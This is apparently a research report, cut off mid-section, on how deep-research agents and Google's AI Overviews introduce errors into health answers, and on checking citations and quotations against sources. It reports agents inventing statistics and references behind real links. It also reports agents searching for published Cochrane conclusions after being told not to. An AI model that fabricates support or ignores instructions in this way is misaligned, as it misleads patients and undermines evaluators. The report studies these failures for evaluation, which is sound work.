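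In one AI-Q run, the error began in Tavily's answer, which stated that a new US Space Force office would feed tracking data into shared databases. None of the retrieved pages mentioned this. The researcher repeated the claim and attached links, and the orchestrator summarised the note accurately, so the reader saw an invented claim with links to three real articles. In another run, a researcher made up a procedure for a Google cloud service, including commands. The orchestrator condensed it into a vaguer sentence, which made the invention harder to recognise.

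### Error rates of the parts

Hirsch and colleagues sampled up to ten sentences or extracts per part for each of 20 questions, for a total of 110 to 200 for each part in the table. The figures are the percentages of these that contained a mistake.

| Task | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | Not tested |
| Summary of one page | None written | 0.9% | 14.9% |
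| Summary of several pages | 62.0% | None written | None written |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter's draft | No reporter | 61.6% | No reporter |
| Orchestrator's final text | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

The parts that handled one page at a time made far fewer mistakes than most of those that combined material. The 0.9% and 62.0% figures are hard to compare, because Tavily's model is undisclosed and its task was to answer a query, not to condense a page. MS-Agent offers a better comparison. It used GPT-5 nano to summarise pages and the larger GPT-5 mini to write notes from those summaries, yet nearly half of the sentences in the notes contained mistakes. The summaries were almost free of errors by this test, so combining them seems to have been the hard part.

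The error rate also depends on the model. TrajectoryKit and MS-Agent both summarise single pages, but their error rates differ by a factor of about 16. The lower rate, 0.9%, is one sentence out of 110, so the true rate could be as high as 5%.

In the final reports, citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. Hallucinations made up about 31% of the traced errors in AI-Q, 11% in MS-Agent and 95% in TrajectoryKit. If the traced errors are typical of all the failed sentences, about 13% of AI-Q's statements that needed a citation were hallucinations, compared with 8% of MS-Agent's and 88% of TrajectoryKit's. By this estimate, MS-Agent hallucinated less often than AI-Q despite its lower citation recall, which is partly due to its reports sometimes citing the code of an internal note that means nothing to the reader.

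TrajectoryKit's orchestrator repeatedly attached precise but invented statistics to real sources. Its reports still scored about as well as MS-Agent's on a standard measure of report quality, so a good score does not show that the numbers in a report are real.

### How the more accurate part causes most of the errors

Errors appeared in 70.8% of the sentences written by AI-Q's researcher agents and 30.9% of those written by its orchestrator. But 84.7% of the traced errors in the final reports began with the orchestrator, 14.8% with a researcher agent and 0.4% with Tavily's answers.

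The orchestrator's measured share of the errors is surprisingly high. If faults passed from the notes into the report as often as they occur in the notes, the orchestrator would introduce errors into 31 of every 100 sentences in the report, and 49 of the other 69 would inherit a fault from the notes. The orchestrator would then account for 39% of the errors, less than half the measured share.

Part of the explanation is that much of what the researchers write never reaches the report. An invented figure in a note does no harm if the orchestrator leaves it out, and a stronger model may be good at leaving out weak material. The orchestrator can also write a sound sentence from a faulty note, for example when the note lacks a link and the orchestrator finds the right one in AI-Q's list of sources.

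The rest of the explanation is that the method stops at the first failure it finds. If a researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops the link, the method counts the error as the orchestrator's uncited output and does not record the invention. In TrajectoryKit, half of the sentences in the researchers' notes contained a mistake, but the orchestrator failed so often that the method attributed every error in the final reports to the orchestrator. Hirsch and colleagues did not measure how much of AI-Q's 84.7% comes from this rule. A flawless orchestrator would remove fewer errors than that figure suggests, because some sentences would still contain mistakes from the notes.

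### Two repairs

Hirsch and colleagues then tested two changes to AI-Q, separately, on 50 questions. The orchestrator normally receives each researcher's note followed by extracts from the cited pages. One change removed the note and kept the extracts, which had a much lower error rate. The other added an instruction to the orchestrator not to use information without citations. The table also gives citation precision, which is how often the citations in a report support the sentences they are attached to.

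| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 64.5% ± 3.9 | 87.6% ± 3.0 | 52.6 |
| Extracts in place of notes | 69.7% ± 4.1 | 94.1% ± 2.0 | 52.4 |
| Instruction about uncited information | 69.6% ± 3.2 | 91.0% ± 2.3 | 52.6 |

Both changes raised citation recall by about five points and left the quality score almost unchanged, but the ± values are standard errors, and they are nearly as large as the gain. If we treat the three versions as independent samples, the difference in recall has a standard error of five to six points, so it could easily be due to chance. Because all three versions answered the same questions, a question-by-question comparison might be more conclusive, but the paper does not report one. The gain in precision from using extracts is better supported, since it is nearly twice its standard error.

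The instruction changed the kind of error more than the number. Uncited output fell from 48% of the orchestrator's errors to 13%, but all citation errors together fell only from 70% to 60%, so the share of the other two citation errors must have risen from about 22% to 47%. Apparently, many sentences that would have had no citation received one that did not fully cover them. Hallucinations rose from 30% to 40% of the orchestrator's errors, so there is no sign that the instruction reduced them.

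Extracts keep the wording of the source, including a "may" that a researcher's note might drop, and neither measure captures this advantage. But an extract with the main result of the drug X trial could easily leave out the sentence about fainting.

### How much the test can show

This test checks only the sentences a summary contains, so a low error rate does not mean that the summary is complete. MS-Agent's page summaries could have omitted the main harm from every trial and still had an error rate of 0.9%.

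The test may also miss some changes of meaning. One of the judge's instructions is to count a sentence as fully supported if the documents support "most information" in it, so a sentence that changes "may reduce" to "reduces" might pass. The test also excluded tables in the final reports, where a medical report may well present doses and side effects.

Human annotators checked the judge on only 50 sentences, all from AI-Q's final reports. Its verdict matched theirs for 76% of the sentences, but with so few sentences the true figure could be anywhere from about 63% to 86%. The annotators also disagreed with each other fairly often. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.71 out of 1, and the judge's agreement with their final decisions was 0.62. The tracing depends on the passages the judge picked as support, and these matched the annotators' choices for 75% of the relevant sentences.

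Nobody checked the judge's verdicts on page summaries, on notes or on the other two agents. Random errors by the judge could hardly produce the gap between 0.9% and 46.6% in MS-Agent, but a systematic error could explain part of it. A supporting passage is harder to find in a large amount of material than on a single page, and if the judge misses it, the test records a hallucination. The rates for parts that combine many sources may therefore be too high.

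The questions covered subjects such as pension funds and cloud software, and none of the paper's examples is medical. On medical questions, Jung and colleagues also found that most failures arose in synthesis. Synthesis failures occurred in 18 of 20 agent logs, and errors in finding or choosing sources occurred in 6.

### Other ways of counting

Studies of other agents disagree about where most errors occur, partly because they count different things. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) divided 2,790 runs on general research questions into stages, and experts labelled the errors with help from language models. Errors appeared in 2.9% of the stages in which the agent searched, 60.5% of those in which it settled on an answer and 51.8% of those in which it wrote the answer up. This agrees with the findings on AI-Q, but the figure for searching is low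 partly because a search that found nothing useful did not count as an error in itself.

Wang and colleagues also found errors in 36.9% of the runs that ended with the right answer. They then tested how well language models could locate errors in a complete record of a run. The best system found the first error in only 24.1% of cases. Hirsch and colleagues gave their judge an easier task, because it compares each part's output only with that part's input, but Wang and colleagues' result is a reason for caution about blaming a single step.

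Searching looks much less reliable in studies that start from wrong answers. Wan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification*, had two annotators compare one agent's failed attempts with solutions by people. They identified 555 errors. The largest group involved finding sources, such as relying on the wrong evidence or searching too generally, and the second largest was faulty reasoning. An agent that never finds the decisive page can still write a well-supported answer from other pages, so a study that counts only unsupported sentences would miss this failure.

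*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) developed a list of failures from about 1,000 reports and found a more even spread. Reasoning accounted for 28% of the failures, retrieval for 33% and writing for 39%. The most common single failures were fabricated content (19%) and gathering too little information (16%). The list also includes shallow analysis and departures from the requested format, which are not errors about the evidence.

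The main weakness can also differ from one agent to the next. Yu and colleagues used GPT-5 to check 100 runs of each of two research agents for three kinds of failure. Open Deep Research strayed from the question in 51 runs and invented content in 25. Step Deep Research strayed in 7 but invented content in 80. The third kind of failure, neglecting contradictions between sources or relying too heavily on one source, occurred in 10 runs of Open Deep Research and 23 of Step Deep Research. The agents ran on different models, so the differences may come as much from the models as from the agents' design.

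Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, also looked at evidence that an agent retrieved but did not use. They tested six agents, including those of Google, OpenAI and Perplexity, on 100 questions chosen because they tend to provoke errors. Each agent fabricated between 10% and 15% of its claims. For a further 7% to 21%, it cited a source that did not support the claim, even though it had retrieved one that did.

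The researchers measured neglect by grouping the retrieved passages by meaning and counting a group as used if the agent drew on any passage in it. Among the most relevant quarter of the groups, the agents ignored 84% of the small ones and 74% of the large ones. A side effect that only one page mentions would form a small group. However, the difference does not prove that agents prefer repeated information, because large groups had more passages that could be used.

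Zhan and colleagues also examined errors that later errors built on. In Google's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57% of these arose in the first third of the run. This does not necessarily conflict with AI-Q's result, because an early mistake can misdirect the search without appearing in the final text. Such cases were rare, with fewer than 2% of the agents' planned steps based on an earlier hallucination.

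*Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) does account for missing evidence when it classifies wrong answers. The needed page may never appear in the search results, it may appear without the agent opening it, or the agent may open it and still draw the wrong conclusion. In one example, the results included three of the four pages needed to identify a mosque, but the agent opened only a list of the largest mosques and named the wrong one. Likewise, if the report of the drug X trial is in seventh place and the agent never opens it, every part of the system can still pass on the pharmacy's claims accurately and with a correct link. The test by Hirsch and colleagues will then detect no error at any step.

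## How reliable are the finished answers?

Patients and doctors rarely have the internal records needed to trace an error through an agent, but anyone can compare its finished answer with a systematic review on the same question, the pages it cites or specialists' advice. These comparisons measure different things, so the same product can do well in one and badly in another.

### Answers compared with Cochrane reviews

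Jung and colleagues built a test set of more than 9,200 questions, with Cochrane reviewers' conclusions as the reference answers. A language model wrote each question from a review's stated objective. Two medical students checked 100 of the questions and judged 92 faithful to the objective.

The main experiments used 268 reviews published after the end of January 2025, when the newest tested model's training data ended. The models could not have learned the reviews' conclusions in training, but they could have found them online. To prevent this, a filter removed the review and any pages that revealed its conclusion, and the search for papers returned only articles older than the review. The filter was triggered in 50% to 82% of Google searches, depending on the system. Agents looked for the published conclusion even when instructed not to.

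To score an answer, a language model splits it into *atomic claims*, single statements that a checker can judge one at a time. A second model, GPT-5.4 mini, acts as an *LLM judge* and decides whether the review supports each claim, contradicts it or does neither. Precision is the share of the answer's claims that the review supports. Recall is the share of the claims in the reviewers' conclusion that the answer covers. The F1 score combines them and is low if either is low:

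F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a review of drug X makes four points in its conclusion: the drug may reduce falls in care-home residents, it may cause fainting, nobody has tested it in people living at home, and larger trials are needed. An answer to the same question contains five claims:

| Claim in the answer | Judged against the review |
|---|---|
| Drug X may reduce falls in care-home residents | Supported |
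| The evidence comes from one randomised trial | Supported |
| Drug X does not cause fainting | Contradicted |
| Drug X costs €40 a month | Not supported |
| Drug X works best together with exercise | Not supported |

The review supports two of the five claims, so precision is 0.40. The answer covers one of the reviewers' four points, so recall is 0.25 and F1 is 0.31.

The next table shows the main results. Each score is an average over all questions, so the F1 values differ slightly from those calculated from the average precision and recall.

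| System | Review blocked? | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 without a search | No search | 0.366 | 0.382 | 0.332 |
| GPT-5.1 with a search | Yes | 0.294 | 0.408 | 0.300 |
| OpenAI's o3 deep research | Yes | 0.441 | 0.342 | 0.337 |
| The same | No | 0.628 | 0.483 | 0.508 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, September 2026 | Yes | 0.440 | 0.450 | 0.411 |

With the reviews blocked, o3 deep research had the best original score, 0.337. GPT-5.1 scored almost the same from memory, and searching lowered its score. The other two models tested both ways were Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gained 0.006 from searching with the reviews blocked, and Gemini 3 Pro, which lost 0.045. Finding and combining studies therefore added little to what these models could write from memory.

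Without the filter, o3 deep research's score rose to 0.508, so much of the benefit of searching came from finding a review that had already answered the question. The score without the filter is the better guide when a review covers the patient's question, while the score with the filter is more relevant for a treatment like drug X, which has one trial and no review.

Newer models have improved unevenly. GPT-6.1 Sol's score of 0.411 comes from a later set of 185 reviews, so different questions may explain some of the gain. On that set, the six other new models scored between 0.299 and 0.324. One of them, Claude Opus 5.5, covered 48% of the reviewers' points, more than any other model, but the reviews supported only 26% of its claims. The project's dashboard, Princeton's *SciConBench* (2026), adds new reviews every month and tests the latest model from each of seven leading laboratories, so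 these scores may soon be out of date.

### What the agents got wrong

Jung and colleagues read 30 of the answers to find typical mistakes. The most serious was getting the direction of an effect wrong. When asked about surgery for bleeding in the brain, o3 deep research answered that large trials had found no significant improvement in survival or recovery. But the Cochrane review concluded that surgery may improve recovery and may reduce deaths. The answer named two trials. If it reported them correctly, the mistake was in how it chose or weighted the studies.

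Another typical mistake was overstating the certainty of the evidence. Gemini 3 Pro's answer described "high-quality evidence" that the DASH diet, an eating plan designed to lower blood pressure, prevents cardiovascular disease. The review rated the certainty of the evidence on heart attacks, strokes and deaths as low or very low. The answer alone does not show where this error began, because a web page could have made the same claim.

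Answers were also too general. A Perplexity model wrote that programmes for children under ten with obesity "consistently improve" physical activity and diet. The review concluded that such programmes may slightly improve quality of life.

The logs of 20 runs show more clearly where the faults arose. Eighteen runs had synthesis failures. Some agents turned "very uncertain" evidence into a claim that a treatment works, even when they had retrieved the review that called it uncertain. Others reported precise effect sizes that appeared in none of the pages they had retrieved. Six runs had source errors, such as agents reading older studies instead of newer, better ones or using studies of the wrong patients. At least four runs must have had both kinds of failure.

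Twenty logs are too few for exact rates, but they suggest that blocking better evidence was not the only reason for the low scores, since an agent can read the right conclusion and still overstate it.

### Google's AI Overviews and OpenEvidence

Jung and colleagues also put the 268 questions to three public services, without blocking anything. Google's AI Overviews are the summaries that appear above ordinary search results, AI Mode is Google's conversational search, and OpenEvidence is the service for clinicians.

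| | AI Overviews | AI Mode | OpenEvidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.384 | 0.361 | 0.522 |
| Claims the review supports | 52.4% | 46.8% | 59.8% |
| Claims the review contradicts | 5.5% | 6.2% | 3.0% |
| Answers with at least one contradicted claim | 56.3% | 59.0% | 50.8% |
| Reviewers' points that the answers cover | 33.6% | 35.2% | 51.7% |

About half of the answers from each service contradicted the review at least once, though the share was slightly lower for OpenEvidence than for AI Overviews. OpenEvidence's answers also contained about 1.7 times as many claims, so they had more chances to include a mistake. A single claim from OpenEvidence was a little over half as likely to contradict the review as one from AI Overviews.

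Unlike ordinary searches, each question ended with a request for a paragraph on the best available evidence, including its strengths, limitations and uncertainty. This probably made the answers longer and more cautious than those people usually see. The questions also specified the patients and treatment precisely, which patients often do not do.

### How harsh is the scoring?

A true statement that the review does not mention counts as unsupported. In the drug X example, the price may be correct, but leaving it out would raise precision from 0.40 to 0.50. The judge also reads only the review's abstract and plain-language summary, so a correct detail from the main text can count against an answer.

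An answer can score poorly even if every claim in it is true, because the answers are much longer than the reviewers' conclusions. The conclusions contain 10 or 11 claims on average, while o3 deep research wrote about 30 per answer with blocking. If a 30-claim answer covered every point in the reviewers' conclusion, and its other claims were true but appeared in neither the abstract nor the plain-language summary, its precision would be about 0.35 and its F1 only 0.52. Almost every answer in the study contained at least one unsupported claim, but this is weak evidence of error because an unsupported claim may still be true.

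Jung and colleagues tried to find the highest possible score by submitting the reviewers' own conclusions as answers to 100 of the questions. These scored 0.95, which shows that an answer matching the reference loses few points. The result does not show what an independent expert would score, because a doctor who wrote a correct answer with a different emphasis would lose points for every useful addition.

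This objection applies less to recall, because extra statements do not lower it. With the reviews blocked, every system covered less than half of the reviewers' points, including the models tested in September 2026. Some of those points may matter little to a patient, but others concern harms or the certainty of the evidence.

The count of contradictions also avoids the problem of missing statements, but it depends on the judge. Two medical doctors labelled 129 claims from the answers to check the judge's verdicts on precision. The judge's verdicts matched their final labels on 83% of the 123 claims used for the check. The doctors had agreed with each other on 69% before discussing their disagreements. The sample is too small to rule out a low rate of false alarms, and even a low rate would have a large effect on long answers. If the judge wrongly reported a contradiction in one claim out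 of 100, about a quarter of answers with 30 claims would contain a false alarm.

The judge may also have missed contradictions. The doctors found that 15% of the claims in their sample contradicted the review, while the judge's figure was no higher than 8.4% for any system in the original experiments or the audit. The doctors' instructions counted an overstatement as a contradiction, which may explain part of the difference. The figures of 56.3% and 50.8% could therefore be too high or too low.

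Another objection is that the test harness could lower a good model's score, because GPT-5 mini condenses every page before the tested model sees it and may do so poorly. Jung and colleagues reply that o3 deep research, which used their harness, and OpenEvidence, which has its own software, had similar scores when nothing was blocked (0.508 and 0.522). The harness is therefore unlikely to explain all of the weakness. But the two systems also use different models and sources, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the page summaries lower scores. Giving models the full text of the pages would test this more directly, at least for models that can process it.

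The filter may also have made the task slightly too hard, because about 7% of the items it blocked in a validation test were harmless. Cochrane reviews can be out of date, although using recent ones makes that less likely here.

### Answers compared with the pages they cite

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) tested whether the overviews match the sources they cite. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, the researchers used software to enter 55,393 trending queries into Google, covering 19 topics from sport to health. An overview appeared for 13.7% of all queries and 64.7% of those worded as questions. The software downloaded the cited pages, and a language model compared each claim in the overviews with them.

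| Label | Share of 98,020 claims | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84.6% | A cited page states the claim |
| Vague | 4.4% | The pages support it in broader terms |
| Ambiguous | 1.4% | The cited pages disagree |
| Incorrect | 2.7% | A cited page contradicts the claim |
| Omitted | 7.0% | No cited page contains the claim |

The last three categories add up to 11.0%, and 58% of the overviews contained at least one such claim. "Omitted" is a confusing name because it means that the *page* lacks something the overview claims. Xu and colleagues did not measure what the overviews left out, so an overview that reported a drug's benefit accurately but left out its harms could get a perfect score.

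The 11.0% figure is probably too high as a measure of Google's errors. The software did not read pages on YouTube, Facebook and other social media, although the overviews often cited them. If those pages supported every failed claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to 5.3%. Weather forecasts also changed after Google wrote an overview but before the software fetched the page.

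The automatic checker gave the same verdict as human annotators on 98 of 100 sampled claims. But the step that split the overviews into claims missed about one fact in six, and nobody knows how often those facts were wrong.

Health had the highest share of claims consistent with the cited pages of any topic, at 94.8%. But only 74 overviews concerned health, and they would contain perhaps 950 claims if they were of average length. They also came from trending searches, which tend to follow the news and so are unlikely to include a question about whether two medicines are safe together.

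### Why one product gets two such different results

The cited pages supported 94.8% of the health claims that Xu and colleagues checked, but the Cochrane reviews supported only 52.4% of the AI Overview claims that Jung and colleagues checked. The two studies used different questions and checkers, but the main reason for the gap is probably that a health overview typically cites about 11 pages, which together cover far more than the abstract of one review.

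The rates of contradiction are much closer. Cited pages contradicted 2.7% of claims across all topics, and Cochrane reviews contradicted 5.5% of claims on medical questions. This suggests that much of what Jung and colleagues counted as unsupported was missing from the review rather than wrong. The remaining difference is consistent with the fact that a summary can match its sources and still be false.

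The overviews cited more credible sites than the first page of ordinary results. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, health sources averaged 0.74 in the overviews and 0.67 on the first page. But source quality had almost no relation to whether claims matched the cited pages (the correlation was about 0.045, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one), so an overview could misreport a reputable site about as easily as a doubtful one.

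That result has limits for medicine. The scores come from credibility ratings of news sites, and about 40% of the cited addresses had no score. The scores rate the publisher, not the evidence on the page, so a reputable newspaper's report on a tiny trial scores as well as its report on a large one. Source quality can also strongly affect whether an answer is true, even if it has no effect on whether the summary is faithful to its sources.

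### Pregnancy and baby care

Google sometimes answers the same search with both an AI Overview and a featured snippet, which is a passage copied from a single web page. In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025), Hu, Baumann and colleagues compared the two for 1,508 real queries about pregnancy and baby care. People judged the answers, rather than a language model.

An overview appeared for 84% of the queries, a snippet for 33% and both for 22%. When both appeared, they were inconsistent in 33% of cases. The figure was 41% for the text that Google had highlighted, which a hurried reader is most likely to see.

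An inconsistency between the overview and the snippet does not show which answer is wrong or which step failed. Both answers may be right for different people, for example if one describes newborns and the other older babies. The two features can also draw on different pages, so they may disagree because of how sources were selected, because a source is wrong, or because the overview changed its source's claims. The snippet is copied directly from its page, but it can omit a sentence that limited the passage's scope.

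Almost all the overviews (97%) were relevant to the query, which is what ranking models are usually built to judge. But only 11% of overviews and 7% of snippets contained any safeguard, such as advice to see a doctor. The researchers also rated the credibility of the most frequently cited sites, and nearly half of the citations were to sites of low or medium credibility. Xu and colleagues reported more favourable results, probably because the two teams asked different questions and defined credibility differently.

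Reassuringly, the overviews did not tend to echo a positive or negative slant in a query's wording, at least when the topic and type of question were the same. In the TREC experiment by Amirshahi and colleagues, however, models gave more wrong answers when questions assumed a false claim. An explicit false claim may be more misleading than a slanted question, and the systems also differed.

Mistakes in answers about pregnancy can easily reach patients. Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 85% of pregnant women had used Google to look up information about it, but only 42% reported checking what they found online with their doctors.

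### The Guardian investigation

In January 2026, a newspaper investigation highlighted individual overviews that specialists considered harmful. The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026) reported that Google had advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, advice that experts called "really dangerous". Specialists said this was the opposite of standard advice and could increase the risk of death, according to Health Tech World's *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026).

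*Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm* (2026), a summary of the investigation on the technology news site Slashdot, describes further cases. One overview wrongly listed the pap test, which screens for cervical cancer, as a test for vaginal cancer. The mental health charity Mind said some summaries on psychosis and eating disorders offered "very dangerous advice". The Eve Appeal, a cancer charity, found that the same search produced different answers at different times, drawn from different sources.

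Gregory (2026) wrote in *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm* that Google had given false information about liver function tests, and that this could endanger people with serious liver disease.

A wrong answer alone seldom shows whether the source, the selection or the summary was at fault. The table gives possible explanations, not findings.

| Case | How the error could have arisen | Can the fault be placed? |
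|---|---|---|
| Diet in pancreatic cancer | A page gave bad advice (source); the system used a page about another illness (selection); the overview dropped the name of the illness that the advice was for (summary) | Not from the answer alone |
| Pap test | A page was wrong (source); the system used a page on cervical cancer (selection); the overview mixed up tests for two cancers (summary) | Not from the answer alone |
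| Liver function tests | A page was wrong (source); its normal values applied to other patients (selection); the overview left out who the values were for (summary) | Not from the answer alone |
| Psychosis and eating disorders | Any of these steps | No, and the general criticism does not identify a particular claim |
| Different answers to the same search | The system used different pages each time | Partly: the selection changed, but either answer could still be wrong for another reason |

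To determine what went wrong in the first three cases, an investigator would need the pages Google used at the time. If one of them contained the bad advice, the overview summarised it faithfully and the problem was the page or Google's selection of it. If none did, the overview introduced the error.

### Google's reply

Google disputed the findings. It said that the vast majority of its overviews were factual, that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots" and that the overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets. Search Engine Journal's article about the investigation adds that Google pointed to the overviews' links to reputable sources.

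Some screenshots might have missed a warning because Google shortens long overviews. Xu and colleagues had to make their software click "Show more" to get the full text. But many users will also read only the visible part, and a warning further down would not make it safe to tell cancer patients to avoid fat.

The comparison with featured snippets is not very reassuring. In the pregnancy audit, the two features disagreed in 33% of the cases in which both appeared. If every disagreement meant that at least one answer was wrong, and both features were equally accurate, each would have been wrong in at least 16% of those cases. The true figure could be lower because some disagreements may be harmless, and the estimate applies to only one subject. Links to reputable sources are not strong evidence of reliability either, because source quality was only weakly related to faithfulness.

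The investigation presented striking examples, not a random sample, so it can't show how common such errors are. Google's phrase "vast majority" doesn't give an error rate either. With more than two billion users, even a rare error can reach many people.

Google later removed some of the health summaries, as Gregory reported on 12 January. The removals protect people who make those searches, but they don't show whether Google fixed the step that caused the errors. If the fault was in how Google selects pages or how the model condenses them, similar questions could still produce bad answers.

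Google has said that its overviews tell people when to seek expert advice or verify the information. Gregory's follow-up article, *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, reported that the company plays down the warnings that its medical advice may be wrong. This is consistent with the pregnancy audit, in which only about one overview in nine contained a safeguard.

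Outsiders have few ways to investigate such cases. In *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, Menczer (2026) argues that when AI advice causes harm, no record exists outside the platform, users have no way to report it, and independent researchers cannot measure the consequences. A public database of AI incidents does include the Guardian's cases, in the OECD's entry *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026). But that entry is an AI-generated summary of press coverage, so it cannot supply the missing evidence about which pages Google used.

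## How can a summary be checked against its sources?

A doctor who doubts a sentence about a drug can open the linked trial report and look for the finding there. Software can do the same for every sentence in an answer, and the simplest checks don't need a language model. It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least computation, because a claim that fails one of them may not need a more demanding check.

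Suppose an answer links to the abstract of the drug X trial and makes three claims, each with a quotation:

- "In the trial, 30% of residents fell on drug X and 36% on placebo." The quotation is "120 of 400 residents (30%) fell, compared with 144 of 400 (36%) on placebo".
- "Drug X lowers the risk of falling by 26%." The quotation is "risk ratio 0.74, 95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.95".
- "Drug X reduces falls in care-home residents." The quotation is "Drug X may reduce falls in care-home residents".

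| Check, from cheapest to dearest | 30% against 36% | 26% lower risk | "Reduces falls" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The address exists and the software fetched the page | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The quotation occurs word for word | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The numbers have the same unit, group and time point | Pass | Fail: wrong group | No numbers |
| The page supports the claim | Pass | Fail | A lenient checker may pass it |
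| The wording keeps the certainty | Pass | Fail: the analysis was exploratory | Fail: "may" is missing |

Two of the three claims are misleading, although the link works and every quotation is exact. The 26% figure applies only to the 300 residents who had fallen in the year before the trial.

### Does the cited page exist?

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes a tool that requests each cited web address. If the server replies that the page does not exist, the tool looks for a copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If it finds no copy to show that the page once existed, it classes the address as probably invented.

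Among ten models and research agents from 2024 and 2025, 3% to 13% of cited URLs were probably invented and 5% to 18% did not work, depending on the system. Google's deep research agent had the highest rates of both. Some of the URLs counted as invented may have been real pages missing from the web archive used to check them. In a separate test on experts' questions, medicine was one of the worst fields. In that field, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's URLs did not work, compared with 7.1% of GPT-5.1's and 5.3% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

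When Rao and colleagues let these three models use the tool while writing, the share of broken addresses in their final answers fell from 4.9–16.0% to less than 1%. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had flagged. The tool could not classify 10% to 20% of the addresses, often because a site blocked automated visitors. In a browser, 89% of a sample of these were live or blocked, so an address the tool cannot classify should not be counted as invented.

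A working link is weak evidence that an agent read the article it cites. The checker in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) passes any link that returns the success code 200, but in the download tests described earlier, about a fifth of such responses had no usable content. Agents also cite pages they never opened. A better check is to look up each citation in the log of fetched pages and confirm that the saved text contains the article.

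### Invented references

Some answers cite an article by its title and authors instead of a link. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers and asked models without web search to supply it. Software searched four bibliographic indexes for each title the models gave and checked whether the identifier, such as a PubMed number, led to the same paper.

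| Result | Share of 24,518 responses |
|---|---|
| No paper with that title | 55.4% |
| Real paper with a matching identifier | 30.9% |
| Real paper without a matching identifier | 12.0% |
| The model declined to answer | 1.7% |

The five models released in 2026 did better, but still invented 35.3% of their references. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, mainly because it declined about half of the requests. When it answered, it invented 21.3% of its references. A system that takes its references from a database should do much better than any of these models. The passages may also have been unusually difficult, since 50 of the 69 contained an invented reference when published.

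The study shows why software has to compare the identifier with the title. One model gave the exact title of a study on fat tissue and the heart, but the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics. Both exist, so checking only one of them would not have caught the error. Author lists also need checking, because they were correct in only 51.7% of cases even when the title and identifier matched. In the incorrect lists, the model had typically named the right first author and invented the others.

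Automatic matching of references works well for clear cases. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes software that scores how closely a reference resembles records in two databases. In a hand check of 100 references, 97% of those labelled as existing did exist, and 88% of those labelled as fabricated were fabricated. The "unresolved" label, used for cases in between, was right only 43% of the time, so a person has to check those.

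Even if an AI system copies a reference accurately from a published article, the cited paper may not exist. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), Topaz led an audit of nearly 2.5 million papers. About one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that did not exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023.

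### The saved page, not the page summary

The remaining checks all compare a claim with a text, and the result depends on which text they use. Suppose a page summary misreports an abstract as showing that "Drug X lowers the risk of falling by 26%", and the final answer repeats the claim. Checking the answer against the abstract would catch the error, but checking it against the page summary would not, because the summary contains the same error.

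A checker that works from page summaries can miss most unsupported claims. Suppose a set of answers contains 110 unsupported claims, 60 of which come from errors in the summaries. The checker will pass all 60. If it catches 90% of the other 50, it finds 45, or 41% of the total, though its developers may believe it finds 90%.

This problem can easily arise because in many systems, including Jung and colleagues' test harness, the model that writes the answer receives only the page summary. Comparing the answer with that summary still helps to find which step introduced an error, so a system should keep both the original page and its summary.

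The software should save each page when it fetches it, since the page may change later. However, the saved copy can be incomplete. Xu and colleagues could save only the visible part of 262 pages behind paywalls, and they warn that their checker may have marked claims as unsupported when the evidence was in the hidden part.

### Does the quotation occur on the page?

A quotation check is a simple text search, but developers have to decide what counts as a match. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, accept exact matches, matches that differ only in capitals, symbols or formatting, and matches with an ellipsis in the middle. Allowing an ellipsis is risky because "Drug X … reduce falls" would match the abstract of the trial, even though the ellipsis replaces "may".

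How often quotations match their sources depends heavily on the model. In *VetScore*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) had six models answer veterinary questions with excerpts from research articles. The share of excerpts that appeared word for word on the cited lines ranged from 42% for Mistral Small 4 to 93% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the excerpts that didn't match differed only in formatting or were accurate paraphrases, but more than 14% of Mistral's excerpts contained invented text. A failed match is therefore a reason to check the page, but it doesn't prove that the text was invented.

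An exact quotation can also fail to support its claim. Zhang and colleagues asked 14 models 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes, gave them sections of four American guidelines and told them to quote the evidence for every claim. Claude Opus 5 supplied an exact quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but its quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them, according to an LLM judge. GPT-5 mini did best, with 78.3% of its claims fully supported.

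Most of Opus's claims were probably sound. Nearly all its quotations supported part of the claim, and when the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%. But a doctor who read only the original quotations could not have confirmed most of the claims.

### Do the numbers mean the same thing?

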